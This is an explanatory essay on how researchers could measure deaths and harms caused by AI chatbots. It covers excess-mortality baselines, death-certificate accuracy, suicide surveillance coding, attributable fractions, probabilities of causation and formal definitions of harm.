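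Kishore and colleagues found less support for the prediction that death rates would be higher in more remote areas, which were without power for longer. They found no clear link between remoteness and the death rate, but with only 38 deaths, they could easily have missed a real link.

### Why a chatbot is harder than a hurricane

A hurricane strikes on a known date, so the years before it contain none of its effects, and the analyst only has to project the baseline a few months ahead. People adopt a technology like a chatbot over several years, so the analyst has to project the baseline over those years, and each one makes it more uncertain.

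Suppose the invented country had a harmful chatbot in 2020 instead of an epidemic. The chatbot causes 2 deaths per 100,000 people in the first year, 4 in the second and 10 by 2024. Over the same period, the five-year average stays at 1,000 and the straight line falls from 940 to 860, so the gap between the two baselines grows from 60 to 140. The chatbot's yearly deaths increase fivefold but are still tiny compared with the uncertainty in the baseline.

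Updating the baseline could make the estimate worse. If mortality would have kept falling by 20 a year without the chatbot but falls by only 18 with it, an analyst who fitted a new line to data from 2020 to 2024 would see a steady fall of 18 a year and no excess, because the new baseline would already include the harm.

For real chatbots, a baseline is also hard to choose because the years just before ChatGPT's release were pandemic years. Forthun and colleagues found substantial excess mortality in Denmark, Finland and Norway in 2022. A baseline that includes 2020 to 2022 is likely to be too high and could hide a real harm. A baseline that stops in 2019 has to be projected seven years ahead to reach 2026, and Levitt and colleagues distrust such long projections. People's health, work and access to doctors also changed over those years for reasons unrelated to AI.

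Sudden changes in a product would give researchers a better chance of detecting its effect on deaths. If a company withdrew a model overnight, or released a feature in one country six months before another, the baseline would only have to be accurate for a short time. The company would need to publish the dates, and researchers would still have to check that nothing else affected deaths in the same weeks.

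The effect would also have to be large enough to detect. At the invented country's death rate, about 10,000 of the health assistant's million users would die in a year from all causes. The ten excess deaths are 0.1% of that total, which typically varies by about 100 through chance alone, so no choice of reference years could make them detectable. Among sepsis deaths alone, ten on top of 90 is an increase of 11%, which is far easier to detect in a large enough group of users. But somebody would then have to decide which deaths were due to sepsis, and excess mortality was meant to avoid such judgements about individual deaths.

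## How reliable are causes of death on death certificates, and could they record AI?

Unlike comparing all deaths with a baseline, counting deaths from a particular cause, such as sepsis or suicide, relies on someone's judgement of why each person died. A doctor, coroner or medical examiner usually records that judgement on a death certificate, and a coder or computer program then uses the certificate to assign one official cause. Errors can occur at either step, and neither was designed with chatbots in mind.

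### One man's certificate

Take the man who died of sepsis after the health assistant told him to rest and drink water. Suppose that an enlarged prostate had stopped his bladder from emptying, which led to a kidney infection and then to sepsis. He also had diabetes, which made the infection harder to fight. His American death certificate might look like this:

| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
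| Part I, line (a): immediate cause | Sepsis |
| Part I, line (b): which was due to | Kidney infection |
| Part I, line (c): which was due to | Enlarged prostate |
| Part II: other conditions that contributed | Diabetes |
| Manner of death | Natural |

Part I of a death certificate lists the chain of causes, working backwards from the death. Part II lists conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of that chain. The manner of death is a separate judgement that classifies the death as natural, an accident, a suicide, a homicide or undetermined.

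Most published statistics count only one underlying cause for each death. US coders choose it using *Instructions for Classifying the Underlying Cause of Death, 2026* (2026), a manual from the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that compiles the country's death statistics. The manual defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. This man's underlying cause is his enlarged prostate, so a ministry that counted sepsis deaths by underlying cause would leave him out. To include him, it would have to search for sepsis anywhere on the certificate.

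The assistant doesn't appear on the death certificate. Its advice delayed him by two days, but a delay is neither a disease nor an injury, and the certificate has no line for why someone didn't go to hospital.

His certificate is easy to code because the doctor filled it in properly. The coder chooses the condition that stands alone on the lowest line, after checking that it could have caused everything above it. If it couldn't, fallback rules apply. One example in the manual lists a blood clot in the lung, due to heart disease, due to influenza. Influenza cannot cause that kind of heart disease, so the coder chooses the heart disease instead. In another example, a doctor attributes pneumonia to "cerebral infarction and hypertensive heart disease". The coder chooses the cerebral infarction, a type of stroke, because the doctor wrote it first. The National Center for Health Statistics concedes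 that these rules are "somewhat arbitrary" and wants coders to ask certifiers what they meant whenever possible.

When someone dies of an injury rather than a disease, the underlying cause is the event or act that produced the injury. If someone dies of a head wound after a car crash, the underlying cause is the crash. For a suicide, it is intentional self-harm by a particular method.

### Certifiers' errors and coders' errors

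A certifier can name the wrong illness, or name the right one in the wrong place on the certificate. Gamage, Adair and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of errors in medical certification*, measured the effect of the second kind of mistake. They took 1,592 correctly completed US certificates, introduced ten common errors one at a time, and ran each version through coding software to see whether the underlying cause of death changed.

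The worst error was giving a vague condition as the underlying cause, which changed the result for more than half of the certificates. Listing competing causes in Part I changed the result for about a third. Putting the causes in the wrong order changed it for only about 8%, because the coding rules usually still led to the right cause. The rules can't correct a wrong diagnosis, though. Gamage and colleagues point out that a certificate without any of these errors may still name a disease that an autopsy would rule out.

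Software now does much of the coding in the United States. The National Center for Health Statistics' *MedCoder* describes a system of the same name, which went into use in June 2022 and handles all deaths from that year onwards. A machine-learning model trained on several years of past coding assigns codes to the common conditions, and an older program with fixed rules still chooses the underlying cause. The model should code pneumonia well because its training data included many thousands of examples, but past certificates can have given it very little basis for coding a death that a doctor attributes to a chatbot.

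### Which causes are reliable?

The usual way to check a diagnosis is an autopsy. In 2003 Shojania and colleagues reviewed 53 series of autopsies for major errors, in which doctors had missed a principal disease or the main cause of death. The median error rate was 23.5%, with a range of 4.1% to 49.8%. The rates vary partly because hospitals differ in which patients they autopsy. A hospital that examines only its puzzling cases will find a higher error rate than one that examines nearly everybody.

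Errors also depend heavily on the disease. *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification* (Mieno, Tanaka and colleagues, 2016) compared the death certificates of 450 patients at a Tokyo hospital for the elderly with the conclusions of two pathologists, who had the autopsy results and clinical records. *A systematic review of post-deployment injury-related mortality among military personnel* (Knapik, Marin and colleagues, 2009) describes two similar checks, in which panels of medical experts reviewed the official causes of veterans' deaths.

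| Deaths | Cause | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients in Tokyo | All causes | 48% |
| | Cancer | 81% |
| | Heart disease | 55% |
| | Pneumonia | 9% |
| US veterans of the Vietnam era | Motor vehicle crashes | 97% |
| | Homicide | 96% |
| | Suicide | 90% |
| Australian veterans of the Vietnam era | Motor vehicle crashes | 98% |
| | Suicide | 98% |
| | Homicide | 90% |

The Tokyo certificates were so inaccurate for pneumonia because doctors often gave it as the underlying cause when it was the last stage of another condition. Pneumonia was the underlying cause on 57 certificates, but pathologists chose it in only 22 cases, and just 10 patients were in both groups. The certificates under-recorded cancer, with 156 deaths compared with 182 after autopsy. The 48% agreement counts only matches on the same detailed code. When Mieno and colleagues used the broad categories found in rough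 national statistics, agreement rose to 70%.

The gap between the Tokyo patients and the veterans is probably real, but it is smaller than the table shows. The patients were 80 years old on average, often with several diseases that could each have killed them. The American panel had police, hospital and medical examiners' records, but it also had the death certificate, which may have made it more likely to choose the same cause. The Australian figure for homicide is based on only about ten deaths.

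A crash or a shooting is easier to classify than pneumonia because it happens at a known time, it leaves physical evidence, and the police investigate. The certifier also doesn't have to work out which of several chronic illnesses came first. Not every type of injury is recorded well, however. *Assessing quality of medical death certification* (Hernández, Ramírez-Villalobos and colleagues, 2011) checked 1,589 deaths in Mexican hospitals against medical records. Among adults, suicide was one of the best-recorded causes, while falls and poisonings were among the worst. The study excluded many violent deaths because the hospitals did not hold the certificates, so it may overstate how accurately suicides are recorded.

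### Why suicides are still missed

A suicide verdict requires evidence of what the dead person intended. The best American source on this is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) National Violent Death Reporting System, which combines death certificates with reports from police and from coroners or medical examiners. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, by Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues, reports 44,917 suicides in the system's 2022 data and another 5,292 deaths of undetermined intent, where the evidence for one explanation was no stronger than for another.

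Poisoning accounts for 61% of the undetermined deaths but only 11% of the suicides. This difference would arise if investigators often couldn't tell a deliberate overdose from an accidental one. If a fifth of the undetermined deaths were really suicides, the suicide total would rise by about 1,060, or 2.4%. More suicides are probably recorded as accidental overdoses, but their number is unknown.

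A death recorded as a suicide usually was one, but some suicides are recorded as something else. These missed suicides could mislead a researcher looking for a small effect of chatbots, because a coroner who finds an explicit chatbot conversation on someone's phone may now record a suicide where a predecessor would have written "undetermined". Recorded suicides would then rise a little even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's decision.

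### How a checkbox doubled the maternal death rate

The US has already tried adding a question to death certificates. Doctors used to leave pregnancy off the certificates of many women who died because of it, so the 2003 standard certificate added a checkbox for whether a woman had been pregnant when she died or during the year before. States adopted it one by one until 2017, and the national maternal death rate rose as they did.

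The National Center for Health Statistics tested how much of the rise in reported maternal mortality came from the pregnancy checkbox by coding the 2018 deaths in two ways. Using the checkbox gave a rate of 17.4 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. The method used in 2002 gave 8.7, close to the 2002 rate of 8.9, so nearly all of the apparent increase came from the change in method.

That comparison doesn't show which rate is right. A death counts as maternal only if it was related to the pregnancy or made worse by it. A tick shows only that the woman was pregnant or had recently been, assuming the certifier ticked the correct box. Some ticks were clearly wrong because the women were far too old to have been pregnant. The agency has since stopped relying on the box for women over 44.

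In 2024 Joseph and colleagues proposed a stricter count of maternal deaths in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, which included a death only if the certifier had mentioned pregnancy among the causes. By that definition the rate was 10.2 in 1999–2002 and 10.4 in 2018–2021, while by the official method it rose from 9.7 to 23.6. The CDC disputed the findings, saying the stricter method was known to miss a substantial number of maternal deaths.

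Either method can miscount maternal deaths. Suppose a woman's heart fails three weeks after she gives birth, and the doctor writes only "cardiomyopathy" and ticks the pregnancy box. Joseph and colleagues would leave her out, although the pregnancy may well have killed her. If the doctor ticked the box for a woman who died of an unrelated cancer, the official method might wrongly count her. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two estimates. But the dispute over the level doesn't change the result of the double coding of 2018, and anyone who read the official series as a record of worsening care would have been badly misled.

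Hernández and colleagues found a related pattern in Mexico. When they simulated populations with different mixes of causes, death certificates overstated maternal deaths where these were rare and understated them where they were common. When a cause is rare, there are few true cases to miss but many other deaths that someone could assign to it by mistake.

### A box for medical error

In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel argued in the *BMJ* that medical error was the third leading cause of death in the United States, after heart disease and cancer. They averaged the rates of death from medical error in a handful of earlier studies and applied the result to all US hospital admissions, which gave about 251,000 deaths a year. They said official statistics could not show this because the coding system has no way to record that a patient died of a mistake. They proposed adding a field to the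 death certificate to record whether a preventable complication of the patient's care had contributed to the death.

This proposal is the closest precedent for a field about AI, because it would ask the certifier to judge whether the death would have happened without somebody's conduct. The criticism of the coding system is largely fair, but experts who read the same medical records disagree about which deaths were preventable.

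In 2001, Hayward and Hofer asked doctors to review deaths in American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. Agreement between them was poor, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After accounting for how ill the patients had been and for the reviewers' disagreement, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of those who died would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best possible care.

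A checkbox could therefore have produced a figure of 23% or 0.5% from the same deaths, depending on its wording. Shojania, the first author of the autopsy review, and Mary Dixon-Woods made a similar criticism of the 251,000 estimate in 2017. They noted that the earlier studies were designed to measure harm to patients in general and found very few deaths, and that a patient who dies after an error has not necessarily died because of it.

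### Where would a chatbot go?

Most of the world, including the United States, codes deaths with the tenth revision of the WHO's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). Its suicide codes, X60 to X84, identify the method but not what led up to the death, such as a divorce, a debt or a conversation with a chatbot. A doctor could write "encouraged by chatbot" on the certificate, but this would not change the official cause.

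ICD-11 is more flexible than ICD-10 because coders can attach extra codes to a cause of death to describe its circumstances. If a code for chatbot use were created, they could attach it this way. But the WHO adopted ICD-11 in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and US coders are still using ICD-10 in 2026.

That leaves the National Violent Death Reporting System, whose purpose is to record circumstances. Trained staff called abstractors read the reports on each death and mark which of several dozen circumstances apply, such as a job problem, an argument or a recent bereavement. Forsberg and colleagues print the whole list for 2022, and it has no entry for chatbots or for internet use of any kind. A few of the existing entries come close:

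- "Disclosed suicidal intent" requires that the person told somebody who had time to intervene. A chatbot isn't a person, so a confession to one would not obviously count.
- "Other addiction" covers dependence on something other than alcohol or drugs, with gambling and sex as examples. An abstractor could use it for someone who talked to a chatbot for ten hours a day, but the tick would look the same as a gambler's.
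- "Left a suicide note" includes emails, videos and other communications, so a last message to a chatbot might qualify.

In *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth*, Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin and colleagues (2025) found the same gap when they studied 29,124 suicides of people aged 10 to 24 between 2013 and 2022. The only relevant variable they could find recorded whether someone had disclosed suicidal thoughts or plans electronically. They instead used the narratives, the short summaries that abstractors write about each death. About a third contained a word or phrase that might refer to online activity, such as "text", "post" or "social media".

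A narrative can already mention a chatbot without any change to the database, but only if an investigator knew about the chatbot and thought it mattered. Investigators learn this mostly from relatives and from searches of the person's devices, and relatives may not know, as with the young woman in Chatterjee (2026), *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that a circumstance recorded in a narrative was probably relevant to the death, but that many relevant circumstances are missing. The omissions aren't random, and Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues cite Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021), *Not discussed*, for the finding that narratives tend to be shorter for men and for some ethnic minorities, and shorter narratives often record fewer circumstances.

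Abstractors don't always code circumstances in the same way. *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (2024) used language-processing software to find inconsistencies in the system's data and identify particular records that were causing them. In the journal version, *A natural language processing approach to detect inconsistencies in death investigation notes* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues warn that these inconsistencies could lead researchers to attribute suicides to the wrong circumstances. As a safeguard, every state must have different abstractors process at least 5% of its cases a second time, and the CDC checks the results. But if trained staff can differ over familiar circumstances, they are likely to differ more over a new one that is in the news.

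This database also includes a circumstance only if investigators judged it relevant to the death, so citing a count of such records as proof that chatbots cause suicide would be circular.

### What a chatbot box would count

Suppose the United States added a box to the death certificate for certifiers to tick if a chatbot had contributed to a suicide. Suppose also that there are 48,824 suicides that year, close to recent annual totals, and that a chatbot contributed to 50 of them. Certifiers tick the box in 80% of those 50 cases and wrongly tick it in only 1% of the others.

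They correctly tick 40 of the 50 true cases (0.80 × 50) and wrongly tick about 488 of the other 48,774 suicides (0.01 × 48,774). The published total is 528, more than ten times the true number, and only 7.6% of those ticks are right.

The same box would also be nearly useless for following a trend:

| | True cases | Correct ticks | Wrong ticks | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 40 | 488 | 528 |
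| Chatbots contribute to twice as many suicides | 100 | 80 | 487 | 567 |
| Certifiers tick wrongly in 2% of cases | 50 | 40 | 975 | 1,015 |
| Chatbots contribute to none | 0 | 0 | 488 | 488 |

If the real harm doubled, the published total would rise by 7%. The total would almost double if one widely reported lawsuit made certifiers slightly more suspicious, even with no change in the harm. The government would still publish a figure of 488 if chatbots had never contributed to a suicide.

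All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a 1% rate of wrong ticks isn't especially pessimistic, given how poorly the doctors in Hayward and Hofer's study agreed about preventable deaths even with full medical records. For at least half of the ticks to be correct, certifiers would have to wrongly tick the box for no more than about one in 1,200 of the other suicides. The result depends on the harm being rare. If chatbots contributed to 5,000 suicides a year, the box would produce about 4,438 ticks, 90% of them correct, and the total would be a fair guide to the true number.

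The box would be more useful for finding cases than for counting them. Reviewers could obtain and read the conversations behind 528 ticks, which they could never do for 48,824 deaths. They would exclude cases where the person had only used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as recipes. They would still miss the ten true cases where nobody ticked the box, and they would still disagree about whether some people would have died anyway.

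### Recording use instead of blame

A better field would record facts that an investigator can check: whether anyone examined the person's phone or computer, whether the person had talked to a chatbot about suicide in the month before death, and, if so, which one. The first matters most because, without it, a blank could mean either that no chatbot was involved or that nobody looked.

The violent death database suits such questions better than the certificate, since its abstractors already work from investigation reports. But it is slow. States have 16 months after the end of a year to complete their records, so those for 2026 are not due until the spring of 2028. Extra questions would also add to the work of the abstractors, who extract the data by hand. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (Ranjit, Cho and colleagues, 2025) explores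 whether language models could help with that work.

Evidence that people who died had used a chatbot would not establish that it caused their deaths either. If 30% of them had talked to a chatbot about their despair, chatbots might be dangerous, or desperate people might turn to whatever is available late at night. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues point out that the database can't be used to estimate the risk of any online activity, because it contains only people who died. Researchers would also need to know how many similar people had the same kind of conversation and lived.

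They would also need to avoid repeating the problems with the pregnancy checkbox. When they introduce the new field, they should code a sample of deaths under both the old and new procedures, as was done for deaths in 2018. Researchers can also apply the new definition to old narratives, much as Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues used a language model to sort ten years of narratives into themes that no abstractor had coded. That would show how often earlier investigators had mentioned a chatbot, but it could not recover conversations on phones that nobody examined in 2023.

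## How do counterfactual methods assign a share of harm to one cause?

A count of people who used a chatbot before they died is far more useful when researchers also know how many similar people lived. Suppose, using invented figures, that they follow 400,000 people who use a health chatbot and 600,000 similar people who don't. Over a year, infections kill 30 in every 100,000 users and 20 in every 100,000 non-users. Assume for now that the two groups differ only in chatbot use and that chance didn't affect the death rates.

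### Shares of a group's deaths

The risk ratio, RR, is the users' risk divided by the non-users' risk, here 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of users' deaths that exceeds what the non-users' rate predicts:

(RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

So 10 of every 30 deaths among users are excess deaths. In the whole population, which includes people who never opened the chatbot, the share also depends on p, the proportion of people exposed. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* uses the standard expression, Levin's formula:

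p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 1/6

Counting the deaths gives the same answer. Infections killed 120 users and 120 non-users, a total of 240 people. If users had died at the same rate as non-users, infections would have killed 200 of the million people. That is 40 fewer deaths, or a sixth of the 240.

The population figure rises with the chatbot's popularity, even if the danger to each user stays the same. It would be 5% if a tenth of people used the chatbot and 29% if four-fifths did. It also depends on who counts as exposed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the extreme example of a researcher who treats being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, and who could report a fraction of 100% without learning anything about the causes of the disease. Similarly, a study that counts everyone who has ever opened the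 chatbot will report a larger share than one that counts only people who asked it about a fever, as long as the extra people have a slightly raised risk.

People often read an attributable fraction as the share of deaths that removing the exposure would prevent. Levine objects that this means little unless someone can name an intervention that would lower the exposed group's risk to the unexposed group's and change nothing else. Better diets and mass liposuction would both reduce obesity among Americans, but they would have different effects on deaths. Withdrawing the chatbot, retraining it and adding a warning would also prevent different shares of deaths, and the figure of one third need not match any of them.

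### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The man with sepsis had an enlarged prostate and diabetes, and an AI assistant had told him to rest. Suppose he would have lived if a surgeon had treated his prostate, if he had not been diabetic, or if the assistant had told him to go to hospital. All three statements can be true at once. A urologist, a diabetes charity and a critic of the assistant could each fairly include his death in their totals, but adding those totals together would count it three times.

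Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives an example with five imaginary deaths. Removing either hepatitis C or smoking alone would have prevented three of them, and removing both would have prevented four. The fractions are therefore 60% for each cause but 80% for both together, because at least two of the same people would have survived with either change. Because of this overlap, subtracting the known fractions from 100% does not give the share of unexplained deaths.

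Some researchers combine fractions by multiplying the shares not attributed to each cause and subtracting the product from 1. *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease*, a study of poor growth in children, uses the formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) to combine overlapping measures of growth. Two causes at 60% each would account for 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of deaths. The result can never exceed 100%, but its accuracy depends on the assumption about how the causes overlap. In the example of the five deaths, the correct figure was 80%, not 84%.

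Adding the shares for separate exposures can give the wrong total even when nobody has both. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, one exposure doubles the risk for 20% of people and another triples it for a different 30%. Levin's formula gives 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54.2%, but the two exposures together account for only 44% of cases. The formula is misapplied here because each calculation treats everyone outside its own exposed group as having the lowest risk, which ignores the extra cases from the other exposure. Dividing each exposure's extra cases by all the cases gives 11% and 33%, which add up to the correct 44%.

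Official death statistics avoid double counting by giving each death one underlying cause, so the shares add up to 100%. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* argues that this makes causes look independent, as if removing one would reduce deaths by exactly the number listed beside it. In a table of "deaths due to" chatbots, loneliness, debt and alcohol, some deaths would appear in several rows if each row included every death that would not have happened but for that cause. If each death were instead assigned to a single cause, the chatbot row would depend on how disputes over which cause to list were settled.

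### The probability that it caused one death

A family wants to know whether the exposure caused one user's death, which a group figure such as a third of 120 cases doesn't show. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity (PN), which expresses the but-for test as a probability. PN is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, given that both happened.

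It would be natural to assume that PN is one third, since a third of the users' deaths are excess deaths. But Tian and Pearl show that the two death rates only limit PN to a range. If r₁ is the risk with the exposure, r₀ is the smaller risk without it, and the groups are otherwise alike, then

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

With 30 deaths per 100,000 users and 20 per 100,000 non-users, the lower bound is 10/30, or one third. The upper bound is 30/30, or 1, because the 30 deaths per 100,000 users are fewer than the 99,980 survivors per 100,000 non-users. The chatbot may have been necessary for anywhere from a third to all of its users' deaths.

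The range is so wide because the chatbot could have prevented deaths as well as causing them. Three different worlds produce the same statistics:

| Per 100,000 users | No deaths prevented | Some prevented | As many as possible prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have died with or without the chatbot | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Died because of the chatbot | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Lived because of the chatbot | 0 | 5 | 20 |
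| Deaths with the chatbot | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Deaths without it | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| PN | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

PN here equals the number of deaths the chatbot prevented plus 10, all divided by 30. A larger randomised trial would not determine PN, because it would only measure more precisely the 30 deaths with the chatbot and the 20 without it, which are the same in every column. It could not count the deaths prevented, because nobody can both give a person the chatbot and withhold it from them. If a court asks whether the chatbot "more likely than not" caused a death, the bounds don't settle the question, because the lower one is below 50% and the upper one is above it.

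Analysts often narrow the range to a single number by assuming that the exposure never prevents the harm, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This rules out every column but the first, so PN equals the attributable fraction, exactly one third. The assumption is reasonable for an exposure like asbestos, because there is no reason to expect it to protect lungs. It is doubtful for a chatbot, which can cause harm by telling one feverish user to stay in bed and prevent it by telling another to call an ambulance. The assumption becomes less plausible as the chatbot's advice improves on average.

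Monotonicity, the assumption that the chatbot never prevents a death, can sometimes be tested. If it holds, the death rate in a population where people choose whether to use the chatbot must lie between the rate if nobody used it and the rate if everybody did. Suppose a trial puts those rates at 20 and 30 per 100,000, but the actual rate in the population is 18. Then the chatbot must be preventing some deaths, unless the trial participants differed from the population. A rate of 24 would be consistent with monotonicity but wouldn't prove it.

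Combining a clinical trial with records of ordinary use can also narrow the bounds, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr A. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The attributable fraction is therefore only 12.5%, which favors the manufacturer. Outside the trial, where half the patients choose the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

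The trial implies that 28 of 2,000 patients outside it would die if nobody took the drug. Among those patients, 28 non-users did die, which accounts for every death that would have happened without the drug. The two users who died would therefore have lived without it, so PN for Mr A is 100%. Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and real data would also have sampling error. But the method could work for a chatbot if a company had both a trial and good records of who chose to use the product.

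These calculations assume that the risk ratio is right. If people who already feel seriously ill are more likely to consult a chatbot, the figures of 30 and 20 come from different kinds of people, and even the lower bound of one third could be too high.

### Deaths that came sooner

As with the health assistant, comparing yearly totals misses deaths that the exposure hastened but that would have happened later in the same year anyway. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, argue that such cases can make up most of the cases to which an exposure contributed. They use "etiologic cases" for all the cases to which the exposure contributed and "excess cases" for those that a comparison of totals finds.

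In one example, a group of former military personnel was exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six of them in the last five years. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, those last six people would otherwise have fallen ill after the study ended. An analyst would therefore expect 18 cases without the radiation and find an excess of six, or 25% of the total, even though the radiation contributed to all 24.

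Alternatively, the radiation may have caused six leukaemias and had no effect on the other 18. The excess is again 25%, but in this case radiation contributed to only 25% of the leukaemias. A perfect comparison group would show 18 expected cases in both situations, so researchers would need to know how radiation causes leukaemia to tell whether it had hastened the other 18.

Death rates have the same weakness. Greenland and Robins calculate that if an exposure halves everyone's remaining life, the death rate can double and stay doubled. The attributable fraction based on those rates is then 50%, although the exposure hastened every death.

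One third may therefore be too low for the health chatbot, even if its advice never saved anybody, because the advice may have hastened some of the other deaths. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* says that courts also count a cause that made a harm happen sooner, and calls it a common fallacy to treat the rate-based fraction as the probability that an exposure contributed to a case. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) says that researchers need much stronger assumptions to estimate the etiologic fraction than the excess fraction, even with a randomised trial.

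The etiologic fraction ignores how much time each person lost, so replacing the excess fraction with it does not solve the problem. A death that came ten seconds early counts as much as one that came 70 years early. Over long periods, the excess fraction can fail to count even deaths that came many years early. Greenland and Robins point out that rabies killed practically everyone who developed it in the nineteenth century, yet its excess deaths after 120 years are zero because all the victims would have died of something by then. Years of life lost, which *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* lists alongside the fractions, would at least distinguish a loss of ten seconds from a loss of 70 years.

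### A scam that would have worked anyway

A cause can fail the but-for test for reasons other than timing, such as a backup that would have led to the same harm. Suppose a fraudster phones a pensioner, reads out a script that a chatbot wrote, and persuades her to transfer her savings. He also has an older script, written by a human accomplice. If the chatbot had refused to help, he would have read the older script, and it would have worked just as well.

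Philosophers call this pre-emption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as two routes to the outcome, of which "only one is actually engaged". In overdetermination, both routes operate, as when the assistant and the nurse each told the man with sepsis to stay at home. The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination. It also clears the chatbot that wrote the script, even though nothing else persuaded the pensioner.

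Lawyers address this problem with the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Hart and Honoré first described and Wright developed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* explains that an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. In the telephone scam, the set could be the chatbot's script, the pensioner's trust in the caller and the bank's approval of the transfer. Without the script, the other two would not have cost her any money. The accomplice's script can't take its place in the set, because he never read it to her. The assistant's advice and the nurse's each belong to a separate sufficient set, so both are causes.

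*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. A determined fraudster with a working script in his drawer is arguably enough to guarantee the loss, and both existed, so the unused script would count as a cause too. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) avoids this by following the chain one step at a time, so that a cause has to be connected to the outcome through events that took place. The unused script fails at the first step because it never led to a call.

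Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation keeps the but-for test but lets the analyst hold some other facts as they really were. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) simplified it into the version that researchers now commonly use. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have happened, changing the cause must change the outcome while the chosen facts stay fixed, and the cause must contain no unnecessary parts. In the telephone scam, the fact to hold fixed is that he did not read out the accomplice's script:

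| | Chatbot's script | Accomplice's script | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Read out | Not read out | Lost |
| But-for test | Removed | Read out instead | Lost |
| Halpern–Pearl test | Removed | Held as not read out | Safe |

The chatbot's script is therefore a cause. The result for the assistant and the nurse differs slightly from the result under NESS. If the nurse's advice is held fixed, the man stays at home with or without the assistant's advice, and the same is true in reverse, so neither piece of advice is a cause alone. If he would have gone to hospital without either, the two together are the cause and each is part of it.

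None of this is settled. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) proposes a principle that any theory of causation should satisfy and argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate it. But the two repairs agree about the pensioner and, unlike the but-for test, identify the chatbot's words as what led her to lose her money.

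If a fraudster scams a woman with a chatbot's script but had another script he could have used, the chatbot's role doesn't show that she would have been better off in a world without chatbots. A bank that wants to compensate victims of AI-written scams could reasonably include her, while a government estimating how much chatbots have added to fraud should leave her out. The argument that he had another script is weaker when a chatbot lets him make more calls. If he could reach 100 people a week by writing scripts by hand and 1,000 with a chatbot, he could have reached at most a tenth of those people without it.

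### Two definitions of harm

Two groups of researchers have used these ideas to define when an AI system harms somebody, but they disagree about which idea to use. *Counterfactual harm* compares a person's well-being with what it would have been under a "default action", and counts any loss as harm and any gain as benefit. Averaged over a group, benefit minus harm equals the ordinary treatment effect.

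The paper's main example, which shows why the split matters, is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| Per 100 patients, compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover but would have died | 30 | 40 |
| Die but would have recovered | 0 | 10 |
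| Net lives saved | 30 | 30 |

The treatments would look equal in a trial that counted survivors, but most doctors would prefer the first because it never kills anyone. An AI system trained only to maximise survival would have no reason to prefer the first. Working out the ten deaths in the second column requires knowing how each treatment works, for the same reason that death rates alone could not determine PN.

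The default action can also distinguish doing harm from failing to help. Suppose a patient dies because nobody gave him Treatment 1. A doctor who withheld it against clinical guidelines did harm, because the natural default was to treat him, whereas a passer-by who walked past only failed to help, since the natural default for a passer-by is to do nothing. A chatbot that declines to answer a question about a fever could be compared with either, but the doctor seems the better comparison if users have come to rely on the chatbot as they would on a nurse.

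*A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action, and Halpern–Pearl causation instead of the but-for test. In its main example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence, which injures him far less than hitting the stationary car would have. Let Bob's well-being be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and let the default level be 1.

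| Steering into the fence, compared with | *Counterfactual harm* | *A Causal Analysis of Harm* |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Benefit of 0.5 | Harm, but not "strict" harm |
| Alerting Bob, if he could have avoided both | Harm of 0.5 | Strict harm |

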